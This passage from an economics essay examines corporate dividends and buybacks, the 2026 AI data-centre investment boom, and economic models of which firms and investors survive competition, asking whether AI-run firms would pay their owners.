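National statistics cover all American corporations, including small ones with few owners. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Corporate Profits after tax with IVA and CCAdj* (2026), put dividends at an annual rate of $2.22 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. (IVA and CCAdj are adjustments to inventories and depreciation.) The dividend figure excludes what companies receive from one another, so it is close to what people and their pension funds get.

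After-tax profits were running at $4.30 trillion a year in the second quarter, according to the bureau's *Corporate Profits After Tax (without IVA and CCAdj)* (2026), and dividends were about 51 percent of that. Dividends had been 60 percent of profits three quarters earlier, but profits then grew by 20 percent and dividends by only 2 percent. Dividends usually lag in a boom because most companies change them slowly. Damodaran found that in every year from 1988 to 2025, more American companies kept their dividend unchanged than changed it.

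Profit left after dividends reached an annual rate of $1.62 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, up by half from a year earlier, according to the bureau's *Net private saving* (2026). Companies spent some of that on share buybacks, which these accounts don't count as distributions of profit.

Companies outside the United States rely more on dividends. Among companies that paid a dividend in 2025, the median payout was about 35 percent of profit in the United States and 59 percent worldwide, according to Damodaran. American owners don't necessarily receive less, because buybacks made up close to 60 percent of the cash that American companies returned. Buybacks' share was above 35 percent in Canada, Britain and Japan, and almost 29 percent in the European Union and its neighbours. Hawker (2026), in *Global share buybacks surge to $1.46trn in 2025*, reports that 52 percent of the companies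 in one worldwide index bought back shares in 2025, up from 36 percent a decade before.

### Young companies keep their profits and old ones pay

Most of the variation in payouts between companies follows their age. In Damodaran's account, a start-up loses money and needs more from investors. A young company that has begun to grow can pay for its own expansion but has no cash left to return. Later it has cash to return and prefers buybacks, which it can stop without disappointing anyone. Once it has large, steady profits and few new projects, it pays regular dividends. Consistent with this pattern, his 2025 figures show that younger companies, both in the United States and worldwide, were less likely to buy back shares and returned less cash relative to their market value.

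*Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, 2004) found that companies are more likely to pay dividends when more of their shareholders' equity is earned equity, meaning profits the company has kept, rather than money raised by selling shares. This share is a better guide to a company's stage of life than its age in years. A company with $100 of equity, for example, is much more likely to pay a dividend if $90 of it is kept profit than if only $10 is. Almost no companies with little or no earned equity paid dividends. The relation held after allowing for size, growth, profitability, debt, cash and past dividends, and the share of earned equity mattered more than either growth or profitability.

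This is encouraging for owners, because the companies that have retained the most profit are usually the ones that pay out. But it doesn't show that retaining profit causes a company to pay out later. A company that never intended to pay out would also build up earned equity, but there have been too few such companies to affect the averages.

DeAngelo and colleagues also calculated how much cash each of the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would hold if it had behaved like a young company and never paid a dividend.

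| | Actual position in 2002 | If they had never paid dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Cash held by the 25 companies | $160 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Cash as a share of total assets | 6% | 51% |

The companies together had $600 billion of long-term debt, so they could have repaid all of it and still had $1.2 trillion. DeAngelo and colleagues argue that companies pay dividends because keeping that much money would eventually become untenable. Managers would control an extra $1.6 trillion without better projects to spend it on or more oversight.

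The calculation assumes that the companies would have run out of good projects and left the money in the bank, which is reasonable for 25 mature companies with human managers. A company that could always find another factory to build would not accumulate an obvious pile of cash, so its shareholders would have less evidence to support a complaint.

### Fewer payers and bigger payments

For a while, companies seemed to stop following the life cycle in which they start paying dividends as they mature. In *Disappearing Dividends* (2001), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that the share of listed American companies paying a dividend, excluding banks and utilities, fell from 66.5 percent in 1978 to 20.8 percent in 1999.

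This was partly because thousands of small, fast-growing companies with low profits had joined the stock market, and such companies had never paid much. But Fama and French also found that companies had become less likely to pay than earlier companies of similar size, profitability and growth.

*Are Dividends Disappearing?* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, 2004) found that total dividends from industrial companies rose between 1978 and 2000, even after inflation, although the number of companies paying them fell by more than half. Most of the companies that stopped had been paying very little, while a few very large companies raised their dividends a lot. Buybacks also grew during this period.

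Kahle and Stulz find that dividends and buybacks combined more than tripled after 2000. They attribute a little over a third of the increase to higher corporate income and nearly two-thirds to companies paying out a larger share of it. Companies had become older and larger on average, and the life cycle predicts that such companies pay out more, but that alone doesn't explain the higher payout rate. Owners as a group received much more even though the typical listed company stopped paying a dividend over the same decades.

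### Companies that pay nothing

How common dividends are among American companies depends on which companies one counts. At the end of 2025, 81.3 percent of the shares in the S&P 500 paid a dividend, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026). The figure was 65.0 percent in its index of medium-sized companies and 57.0 percent in its index of small ones. Among American shares outside the S&P 500, only 19.4 percent paid. Damodaran, whose sample includes many tiny companies, finds that fewer than 30 percent of American companies pay dividends.

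Many companies that pay no dividend have no profit to distribute. Worldwide, about 70 percent of the companies that made money in 2025 paid a dividend, compared with almost 18 percent of those that lost money. Other companies that pay no dividend return cash through buybacks alone.

Some large, profitable companies go a decade or more without paying a dividend. Microsoft joined the stock market in 1986 and paid its first dividend in 2003. Oracle also listed in 1986 and waited until 2009. Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed in 2004 and paid its first dividend twenty years later. Meta paid its first twelve years after listing. Apple stopped paying dividends in 1995 and didn't start again until 2012. It has since become the biggest buyer of its own shares, spending $755 billion on buybacks in the ten years to September 2025.

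Amazon has been a listed company since 1997 and has never paid a dividend. It last bought back shares in 2022, spending about $6 billion, which is tiny for a company of its size. Its early shareholders became rich by selling to other investors. Apart from Berkshire Hathaway, it is probably the best-known example of a company whose owners have done well for decades while receiving almost no money from it.

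These histories show that successful technology companies normally wait a long time before paying out profits, but usually do so eventually. They don't prove that every such company will, and the list is biased toward companies that grew large enough to pay, because people remember those.

### Whether companies as a group give back more than they absorb

Even if old companies pay out generously, new ones might absorb everything they pay out, in which case owners as a group could never take any money out. Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser devised a test for this in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (1989).

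Abel and colleagues asked whether capital earns more than the economy's growth rate, the condition discussed earlier for bubbles. Economists don't know which return to use for this comparison. Government bonds have often paid less than the growth rate, while shares have usually returned more. Abel and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at flows of money.

Suppose an economy has K dollars of capital, which earns a return of r after depreciation and grows at a rate of g. Owners earn rK each year and have to put gK back in to keep the capital growing, which leaves:

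**Money paid out by business as a whole = rK − gK = (r − g)K**

If K is $100, the return r is 10 percent and growth g is 3 percent, owners can take out $7 a year. If the return is only 2 percent, they have to put in $1 a year for as long as the economy grows at 3 percent. So we can tell whether r is above g by comparing the income from capital with investment, without measuring either rate.

Returns vary from year to year, so Abel and colleagues proved a version of the test that allows for uncertainty. If income from capital always exceeds investment by at least a fixed fraction of the capital's market value, the economy doesn't have too much capital. If investment always exceeds income by such a margin, it has too much, and people could consume more now without anyone having less later. If income is higher in some years and investment in others, the test is inconclusive.

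In the United States, income from capital exceeded investment in every year from 1929. The same was true in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan from 1960 to 1984. Businesses as a whole in all seven countries were therefore paying more to their owners and lenders than they took in from them, usually by a comfortable margin.

François Geerolf challenged this in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, first circulated in 2013. He pointed out that the income side included rent from land, which nobody has to produce, and part of the income of self-employed people, which is pay for their own work. Neither is a return on machines and buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy reports $30 of income from capital and invests $24, so it seems to pass with $6 to spare. If $5 of the income is land rent and $4 is pay for the work of shopkeepers and farmers, only $21 is left, less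 than the $24 invested, so the economy fails.

With newer data on both items, Geerolf found that no advanced economy clearly met the condition for passing, and that Japan and South Korea had definitely built too much capital. His result depends on estimates of land rents, which are uncertain in most countries. The result also matters less for whether people can live on what they own than for whether a country invests too much, because land rent is income that somebody receives. But if he is right about Japan and South Korea, the owners of machines and buildings there had together invested more than they took out.

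The test also counts interest as money returned to investors, so an economy could pass even if its companies paid lenders a great deal and shareholders nothing.

### State companies in China

The Chinese constitution describes state-owned companies as owned by the whole people, but from 1994 to 2007 they paid the state no dividends. The government let them keep their after-tax profits when it reformed taxes in 1994, at a time when many of them were losing money.

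By the mid-2000s many of them were very profitable. Some had listed subsidiaries that paid dividends, but the state's share went to an unlisted parent company, which kept it. As with Alexander's battery company, one company in the chain of ownership that pays nothing is enough to keep profits from the final owner. In the World Bank paper *SOE Dividends: How Much and to Whom?* (2005), Louis Kuijs, William Mako and Chunlin Zhang argued that the companies should start paying dividends and that the money should go to the public budget.

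China's government began to collect dividends from state-owned companies in 2007. Companies in industries such as oil, power and tobacco had to pay 10 percent of their profit, and most others 5 percent. Defence companies paid nothing at first. In 2013 the Communist Party set a target of 30 percent by 2020. By 2014 the rates for companies that had to pay ranged from 10 to 25 percent.

For years most of this money went into a separate budget that the government spent largely on state companies, so citizens saw little of it. A more direct reform began in 2017, when the government decided to transfer 10 percent of its shares in many state companies to social security funds. By the end of 2020, the transfers covered 93 centrally owned companies and financial institutions and totaled about 1.68 trillion yuan of state capital. Pension funds have to pay retirees every month, so they have a reason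 to seek dividends, whereas a ministry may not.

Regulators have also pressed both state-owned and private listed companies to pay more dividends. Under rules from 2024, the stock exchanges attach a warning label to the shares of profitable companies that pay out very little over three years. Companies listed in mainland China paid about 2.4 trillion yuan in dividends for 2024, a record.

The state taxed its companies throughout, so the public received some money from them even during the thirteen years without dividends. The companies weren't short of money for most of that time, and nobody had hidden the profits, but the owners, more than a billion people, had no way to ask for them.

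### Japanese companies with too much cash

Japanese shareholders have had much better legal rights. A simple majority at the annual meeting can normally set the dividend. Many companies nevertheless kept large amounts of cash for decades, partly because companies and their banks, suppliers and customers held one another's shares and voted with management. The collapse of share and land prices after 1990 made managers even more cautious, since companies with cash didn't need to rely on troubled banks.

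Reform came mostly through codes of conduct and publicity. Japan introduced a code for institutional investors in 2014 and one for companies in 2015. In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies to explain how they would earn more than their cost of capital, and singled out those whose shares sold for less than the net assets in their accounts. About half the companies in its top section were in that position. The exchange later began publishing lists of companies that had responded, which embarrassed the rest.

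Japanese companies announced more than 15 trillion yen of buybacks in 2024, up from roughly 10 trillion in 2023. By 2025 buybacks made up more than 35 percent of their payouts, according to Damodaran, a share similar to Britain's. Accumulated retained earnings at non-financial companies also rose, from about 601 trillion yen to about 637 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance. Payouts and retained earnings could both rise because profits grew enough to cover them. Much of the retained money is in factories and foreign subsidiaries instead of bank accounts.

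Higher share prices and foreign activist investors also encouraged the change. The exchange could not order any company to pay, and owners' legal rights had been much the same for decades. But it made public the companies' reasons for keeping cash, at a time when friendly shareholders were already selling their stakes.

### What the AI build-out has done to payouts

American technology companies have recently moved in the opposite direction. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment between July and September 2026, mainly on data centres for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that this was 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

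| Company | Planned investment in 2026 | Buybacks, October 2024 to September 2025 | Buybacks, January to September 2026 | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | none | none | never |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $55.8 billion | none | since 2024 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $20.0 billion | nearly $13.6 billion | since 2003 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $44.2 billion | none | since 2024 |

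(The investment plans come from Fitzgerald, the earlier buybacks from S&P Dow Jones Indices and the later ones from an analysis by the news agency Reuters.)

*Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) gives the Reuters analysis, which covers the four companies and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' operations brought in a record $542.9 billion, and they invested $556.9 billion. Their combined free cash flow, after subtracting all investment, fell from a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $14 billion. This was the first time in data going back to 2011 that they had invested more than they took in.

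The cut in payouts came entirely from buybacks. The five companies reduced them by 83 percent, to $13.6 billion, but raised dividends from $33.9 billion to $37 billion. Total payouts were 9.3 percent of cash from operations, down from 27.4 percent the year before. Since the companies had no free cash flow, they in effect made these payments from savings, borrowing or share sales. Damodaran thinks companies in that position should stop making payouts, but about 37 percent of the companies around the world that returned cash in 2025 had negative free cash flow by his measure.

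Alphabet was very profitable in its third quarter but still needed to raise money. It made a profit of $26.2 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), but spent $51.4 billion on investment, 21 percent more than its operations brought in. Depreciation spreads the cost of a data centre over many years' profits, while the company has to pay the builders upfront. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes. Its dividend had cost about $2.5 billion a quarter in 2025, so its net payout to shareholders, after subtracting the share sales, was probably around minus $10 billion. In the same quarter a year earlier, it had bought back $11.5 billion of shares.

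Amazon was a more extreme case, investing $75.9 billion in the quarter while its operations generated $42.4 billion. It raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt.

Treated as a whole economy, these five companies would fail Abel and colleagues' test for 2026, but much of what they spend becomes revenue for others. Neuberger compares companies that spend heavily on AI with those that receive the money, such as makers of chips and equipment. In the twelve months to June 2026, the spenders cut buybacks by 32 percent to $85 billion, while the receivers raised theirs by 12 percent to $100 billion. The receivers' increase of about $11 billion offset about a quarter of the spenders' $40 billion cut. Other technology companies also raised buybacks. Worldwide, technology overtook finance as the largest source of buybacks in the second quarter of 2026, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks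 jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026).

### How holders of OpenAI and Anthropic shares have sold

Alphabet shareholders who don't sell in a buyback can still sell on the stock market in seconds. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the world's most valuable companies while still private, and their shareholders could sell only when the company arranged or allowed it.

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. None of the money came from OpenAI, so the sale added nothing to net payout.

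Earlier that year, Anthropic instead offered to buy employees' shares itself, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. People who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to a fifth of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each. This buyback was a payout on paper, but Anthropic's net payout for the year was far below zero because it had just raised $3.5 billion by selling new shares. It was also spending more than it earned, so the money for the buyback effectively came from the new investors.

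In both cases, employees sold shares to pay for houses and school fees years before the company had any profit to distribute. They could because other investors had plenty of money from other sources and expected the shares to rise in value.

### Why heavy investment doesn't mean payment will never come

The figures don't yet show that the build-out is the start of endless reinvestment because, as Christiano argued, we can't tell from heavy investment who will get the proceeds.

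Suppose a company generates $40 a year in cash and could pay out all of it. Instead, for three years it raises $10 a year from its shareholders and spends $50 a year on data centres, then stops expanding and pays out everything it earns. If the data centres together add $25 a year for ever, after the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, owners who require a 10 percent return are about $63 better off in present value than if the company had paid out its cash from the start. If the data centres add only $10 a year, the owners are about $49 worse off. Payouts are the same in both cases for the first three years, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart during that time, and the owners eventually receive more than $40 a year in both.

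Owners today are more likely to lose a lot of money because the data centres are a poor investment, as oil exploration was in the early 1980s, than to be permanently unable to collect their profits. People still make the investment decisions at these companies, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI system in charge would do.

What the companies cut also suggests they see the squeeze as temporary. They stopped buybacks, which they can resume in any quarter, but kept paying dividends, which shareholders treat as a promise. Alphabet went from $55.8 billion of buybacks in a year to none, and it could return to that level just as quickly if it stopped expanding.

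It might not choose to. Each new generation of AI could justify another round of data centres, so there would be a good reason to wait every year, as with the company that always earns 12 percent. We can't tell from the level of investment during a boom whether this is happening. A company's behaviour after its good projects run out is much better evidence, and many Japanese companies kept their cash for decades after theirs ran out.

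## Whether competition favours firms that never pay out

Critch feared that AI-run firms would have to reinvest all their profit, because any firm that paid its owners would fall behind. For example, suppose two firms start with $100 each and earn 10 percent a year on their assets. The first reinvests all its profit, while the second pays out 3 percent of its assets every year and reinvests the rest of its profit.

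| After | Assets of the firm that pays nothing | Assets of the firm that pays 3 percent | Paying firm's share of the total | Its next yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | $100 | $100 | 50% | $3 |
| 30 years | $1,745 | $761 | 30% | $23 |
| 100 years | $1.4 million | $86,800 | 6% | $2,600 |
| 200 years | $19 billion | $75 million | 0.4% | $2.3 million |

The paying firm ends up with almost none of the combined assets, and a smaller payout would only delay this. But the paying firm's owners receive more money every year, while the owners of the firm that never pays out have received nothing in two centuries.

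Economists have proved results of this kind about whole economies, households, investors and firms. The results differ a good deal in what the winner does with its wealth.

### Von Neumann's fastest-growing economy

The mathematician John von Neumann published the purest version in 1937. He imagined an economy with a fixed list of production methods, each of which turns some goods into others a year later, and with no shortage of land or raw materials. He asked how fast it could grow if every good grew at the same rate. Let x list how much the economy uses each method, A the inputs each method needs, and B what each method produces. The answer is the largest α for which

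**Bx ≥ αAx**

At that α, each year's output of every good is at least α times what went into making it.

The earlier loop of steel and robots, in which each robot takes 2 tons of steel to build and yields 3 tons, is a small example. If each step takes a year, the loop can grow by about 22 percent a year, so 100 robots and 245 tons of steel become about 122 robots and 300 tons a year later. It grows this fast only if the owners turn all the steel into robots. They could instead keep the number of robots at 100 and take out 100 tons of steel a year forever, but then the loop would not grow.

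Von Neumann assumed that owners reinvest all their income, and he counted workers' food and other necessities as inputs, like fuel. In his solution, the growth rate g equals the interest rate r. By the formula behind Abel and colleagues' test, businesses with capital K pay out (r − g)K, which is zero when the two rates are equal.

In von Neumann's model, workers are fed only because production requires their labour. If machines did all the work, the economy could grow at its maximum rate without feeding anyone. But von Neumann calculated only how fast an economy could grow. How fast competition would make it grow depends on who ends up owning the capital.

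### The most patient household

In a 1928 paper, Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into two classes, with the most patient people owning all the capital. Hayashi (2020) explains that this happens regardless of what households earn or own at the start, and credits Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) with one of the first proofs.

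Suppose three households need yearly returns of 3, 5 and 8 percent to be willing to put off spending, and capital earns 10 percent. All three save. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less output, and the return falls. Once it drops below 8 percent, the least patient household starts to spend its capital. Below 5 percent, the middle household does too. The most patient household keeps saving until the return reaches 3 percent. By then it owns all the capital, and the other two live on their wages.

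The winner then stops accumulating and spends its whole income. Ramsey's winner is patient, but it saves in order to consume, so this result doesn't support the idea that competition selects owners who never consume.

Diminishing returns stop anyone from growing for ever, but in Ramsey's model they also make the biggest saver win, by driving the less patient households' capital down to nothing. Suppose instead that robots can do all the work, so that the return stays at 10 percent however many robots there are. Under a standard assumption about tastes (logarithmic utility), the three households spend 3, 5 and 8 percent of their wealth each year, and their wealth grows at 7, 5 and 2 percent. If they start with $100 each, the least patient household has less than 1 percent of the total after a century. But by then it spends about $59 a year, up from $8, and its spending will keep growing.

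Even with diminishing returns, the most patient households don't always end up owning everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin modelled an economy with a steady flow of new households that arrive with no capital. They found that in the long run, either the most patient households own everything, as Ramsey expected, or less patient households keep some capital too.

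Another problem is that the proof assumes no household is big enough to affect the interest rate, but a household that owned all the capital would be.

### Which investors survive

Ramsey's households face no risk. In 1992, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked what happens when investors must also bet on an uncertain future. They review this work in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007).

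In their 1992 model, each trader follows a rule for what fraction of her wealth to save each year and how to divide her savings among assets. If one trader's rule gives her share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate, she eventually owns everything. The best rule is to save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and to put money on each outcome in proportion to its true probability. This is a version of the Kelly rule, a formula for gamblers who want their money to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

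A high saving rate may not make up for bad judgment. Suppose it rains in half of all years, and each year two traders buy two kinds of claim, one that pays if it rains and one that pays if it stays dry. The first trader saves 95 percent of her wealth and splits it evenly between the two. The second saves 99 percent of his but puts 70 percent of that on rain. His wealth relative to hers rises by about 46 percent after a wet year and falls by about 37 percent after a dry one. One year of each leaves it about 9 percent lower, so over time she ends up with nearly all the wealth, even though she spends 5 percent of hers each year and he spends only 1 percent of his.

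If two investors both judged the odds correctly, the one who spent a smaller share of his wealth would displace the other. This is probably the best formal support for the argument that competition favours firms that never pay out. An AI-run fund that spent 0.1 percent of its wealth a year and made no mistakes about the odds would displace investors who always spent 1 percent or more.

The traders in the 1992 model follow fixed rules. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) instead studied people who choose how much to consume now and how much to save for later consumption. When people can trade claims on every possible event, survival depends on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their taste for risk. This result can fail when some of these claims are missing. Optimists may bid up the price of an asset so far that sensible investors decide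 to spend more now. That is the right decision for them, but they save less and are driven out of the market.

The 2006 result applies only to economies whose total output stays within fixed bounds, whereas people who make the argument about AI-run firms usually imagine output growing thousands of times over. In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley also showed that their conditions for survival were necessary but not sufficient, so an investor can be as patient and well informed as anyone and still disappear.

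### Which firms survive

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled firms that can grow only from retained earnings. Each firm has one owner, who divides its revenue every year between her own consumption and next year's inputs. An owner's survival depends on her patience multiplied by her firm's return. If one owner values a dollar next year at 98 cents and earns 8 percent, her score is 0.98 × 1.08 = 1.058. If another values it at 95 cents and earns 12 percent, her score is 0.95 × 1.12 = 1.064. The less patient owner drives out the more patient one if the gap in returns lasts.

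Firms in the model cannot raise money from outside, which is the easiest way for a firm that pays its owners to keep up. By Miller and Modigliani's reasoning, the second firm in the opening table could pay out $3, sell $3 of new shares and grow as fast as its rival. If selling shares costs 7 percent of the amount raised, as the earlier estimates for large companies suggest, the firm would lose 21 cents a year for each $100 of assets. After a century it would be about 17 percent smaller than the firm that paid nothing, compared with 94 percent smaller if it sold no shares.

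When Blume and Easley added a capital market to their model, competition selected among investors instead of firms. A badly run firm survives as long as investors who believe in it have money, and a well-run firm can pay out as much as it likes if someone else will fund its growth. That funding has to come from savings, so if all shareholders spent their dividends, nobody would buy the new shares. Outside finance therefore lets a firm grow without retaining its profits, but a person's wealth still depends on how much she spends.

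Another reason to keep profits is to survive bad luck. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models firms with uncertain earnings that go bankrupt when their capital runs out. Each extra unit of capital is worth less to a firm than the last, so a manager who wants to maximize the present value of payouts lets capital build up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. A firm managed this way eventually goes bankrupt after a run of losses.

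Suppose a firm has $30 in reserve and each year gains $10 with a 60 percent chance or loses $10 with a 40 percent chance, so it earns $2 on average. Its chances depend on what it pays:

- If it pays out everything above $30, it is certain to fail eventually.
- If it pays $1 a year, it has roughly an even chance of lasting for ever.
- If it pays nothing, it has a 70 percent chance of lasting for ever.

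Dutta and Radner concluded that after a long time, almost none of the surviving firms will have maximized the value of their payouts. This contradicts the usual view that competition weeds out firms that don't serve their owners. But a firm can survive while paying its owners regularly, as long as it pays less than it earns on average. In one of their examples, outside investors receive the full market return, and the firm builds its reserve from money the entrepreneur could have taken for himself.

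They also acknowledge that their conclusion would fail if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only firms that maximized payouts. Software that runs a company well may be much easier to copy than a talented manager, so AI might bring the world closer to this case. The threat of a takeover could also limit how much a firm accumulates, as in Marris's model.

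### What spending costs an owner

Christiano estimated that if the average person saves 99 percent of income and he saves only 95 percent, his share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

This overstates the loss if everyone earns the same return. With continuous compounding, wealth grows at the saving rate times the return, so when the economy has grown 10,000-fold, a person who saves a fraction s of her income has multiplied her wealth by:

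**10,000^(s / 0.99)**

For s = 0.95 this is about 6,890, so her share has fallen to 69 percent of what it was. Her share would halve only after growth of about 28 million-fold.

His figure is right if the saving rates apply to wealth instead of income, as in Blume and Easley's 1992 model. Her share is then multiplied by 0.95/0.99 every period and halves in about 17 periods. The economy would have to grow by about 72 percent per period to grow 10,000-fold in that time. Her share would also halve if the saving rates applied to income but her investments earned 9.6 percent while everyone else's earned 10.

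The next table assumes that she starts with $100, that all investments earn 10 percent and that other people save 99 percent of their income. The economy then takes about 93 years to grow 10,000-fold.

| Her saving rate | Growth of her wealth | Share she keeps, relative to the start | Yearly spending at the start | Yearly spending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,975-fold | 110% | $0 | $0 |
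| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| 95% | 6,893-fold | 69% | $0.50 | $3,446 |
| 90% | 4,329-fold | 43% | $1.00 | $4,329 |
| 80% | 1,707-fold | 17% | $2.00 | $3,415 |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% | $5.00 | $524 |

Someone who saves half her income loses 99 percent of her share of the world but spends 105 times as much at the end as at the start. Someone who saves 90 percent loses more than half of hers and is the biggest spender in the table after 93 years. Someone who never spends anything ends with a slightly larger share but gets no use from it.

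Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he worried more about the early years, when firms that pursued only growth might quickly outcompete the rest. The table doesn't resolve this worry, because in it a firm that falls slightly behind still earns 10 percent. In an industry where the largest firm takes nearly all the customers, a firm that was 5 percent smaller at the wrong moment could lose everything. Christiano's case, which is strong if returns don't depend on size, is weak if survival depends on being first.

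### Land, taxes and war

A smaller share also hurts when people want things that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Suppose land rents rise 10,000-fold along with the economy. The person who saved half her income now spends $524 a year, which rents only as much land as 5 cents did at the start. Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger, in which people have more money but can't afford land.

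In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on who will own wealth once machines can do all work, Trammell and Patel (2025) put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 percent. They see little sign of it rising soon, though they expect it to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Even if landowners' share of income stays at 5 percent, rents on a fixed amount of land rise as fast as the economy. Energy is less of a problem as long as people can build more solar panels.

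Taxes work in the other direction. Suppose each of the two firms in the opening table has one owner, and a government taxes both owners' wealth at 1 percent a year and divides the money equally between them. The owner who takes payouts then settles at about 14 percent of their combined wealth, instead of shrinking towards zero. Christiano pointed out that real taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

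Such a tax works only if firms can't easily escape it, and Trammell and Patel expect escape to become easier. They describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade, or after one year if it earns 100 percent. A country that attracted capital this way might soon outgrow all the others and could then ignore their threats. They therefore think an effective tax would need agreement among governments.

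War and theft could easily matter more than saving rates. At a 10 percent return, saving 95 percent of income instead of 99 slows the growth of a person's wealth by 0.4 percentage points a year. Losing a third of her assets in one war would reduce her wealth as much as a century of that extra spending. Large fortunes may be more tempting to steal, but their owners can also afford better defences, or may do the stealing themselves. If so, someone with 1 percent of the world's wealth may be unable to count on keeping it, even if she is much richer than her ancestors.

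### Who would own the capital after full automation

Trammell and Patel argue that automation would remove the main force that has kept fortunes from growing without limit. In the past, machines needed workers, so when rich people built more machines, wages rose and the return on each machine fell. Once robots can run the machines and build more robots, that stops happening, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns capital.

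Ownership is already very unequal. In 2023, the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half owned 1 percent. If everyone had the same tax rate, savings rate and return, and nobody suffered sudden losses, inequality would stay at some very high level. But rich people tend to save more, and they can buy into private companies closed to small investors. Private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

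They conclude that wealth will concentrate among people who start out richest, save the most, take roughly the risks that the Kelly rule recommends, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this way. Heirs who spend a fortune could never earn it back. They expect family trusts and slow-spending foundations to own a growing part of the world, since the American rule that foundations spend 5 percent a year would hardly matter if capital earned several times that. One of their proposals is a similar spending requirement for individuals, set high enough to stop the biggest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's.

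They are writing about inequality between people, and they assume that companies pay their owners. They expect index fund dividends to rise.

Some people expect a single conglomerate to end up owning everything. In their scenario, every investor tells an AI system to earn the highest possible return. The systems are equally clever, so they find the same opportunities, and industries such as chip-making become almost impossible to enter. Human-run companies become harder to manage as they grow, but an AI system can copy itself to run each new division. Whichever firm compounds fastest keeps moving into the next-best industry, where it outspends or merges with the existing firms.

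It is doubtful that a fast-growing firm would end up owning everything. If all the AI systems are equally good, a firm gets ahead mostly by luck, and an investor who owned a little of every firm would own part of the winner too. A merger also gives the old owners shares or cash, so they still have a claim. A more serious worry is that whoever controls the conglomerate might use its power to change the law or take what the small shareholders own. The small shareholders would then lose because their rights were weak rather than because their firm had paid dividends.

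Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The first claim matters here because, in Kaldor's model, shareholders need wage earners to sell to. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that key assumptions in economic debates about AI often go unstated and are sometimes absurd. In *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, a Forethought interview about the essay, Trammell has since discussed how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without labour. Such a measure would help test Trammell and Patel's forecast, which fails if each new robot adds much less than the last.

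A reader of the essay objected that AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, would probably end up owning the capital. Rapid change would create new kinds of assets that people didn't understand and index funds didn't cover, and AI systems would be better at choosing which ones to buy. The human share of capital would then fall to roughly zero.

This doesn't require AI systems to save more than people do. Suppose people's investments earn 8 percent a year, funds that AI systems control earn 10 percent, and both reinvest everything. After a century, the ratio of people's wealth to the funds' wealth would be about a sixth of what it was at the start. People would fall behind by about as much if they earned 10 percent and spent a fifth of their income, but they would have benefited from what they spent.

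## Whether owners could make an AI-run firm pay

An AI-run firm can afford to pay its owners and still grow, but they may not be able to force it to pay. Human managers pay owners partly because lenders, bidders, shareholders and judges can put pressure on them. That pressure depends on what the firm needs or what its managers fear, and both may be different in an AI-run firm.

### The need for outside money

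A firm needs investors when it wants to grow faster than its profits can fund. In the symbols used for Marris's model, a firm with assets of K and a profit rate of p that plans to grow at g has to raise (g − p)K a year, even if it pays out nothing. With $100 of assets, a 10 percent profit rate and plans to grow by 30 percent, it needs $20 from investors this year. If the profit rate rises to 40 percent, it needs nothing from them and has $10 left over.

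AI could raise both rates, so it is hard to predict how many firms would still need to raise money from investors. In 2026 planned investment exceeded profits, and even Alphabet sold shares to pay for data centres. That gives investors a chance to set terms they may not get later. Delaware law, for example, lets a company issue shares that the holder can require it to buy back. Investors who want money in 2040 would do well to ask for this right while the firm still needs them, though a firm with many willing investors can refuse.

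### Bidders and voters

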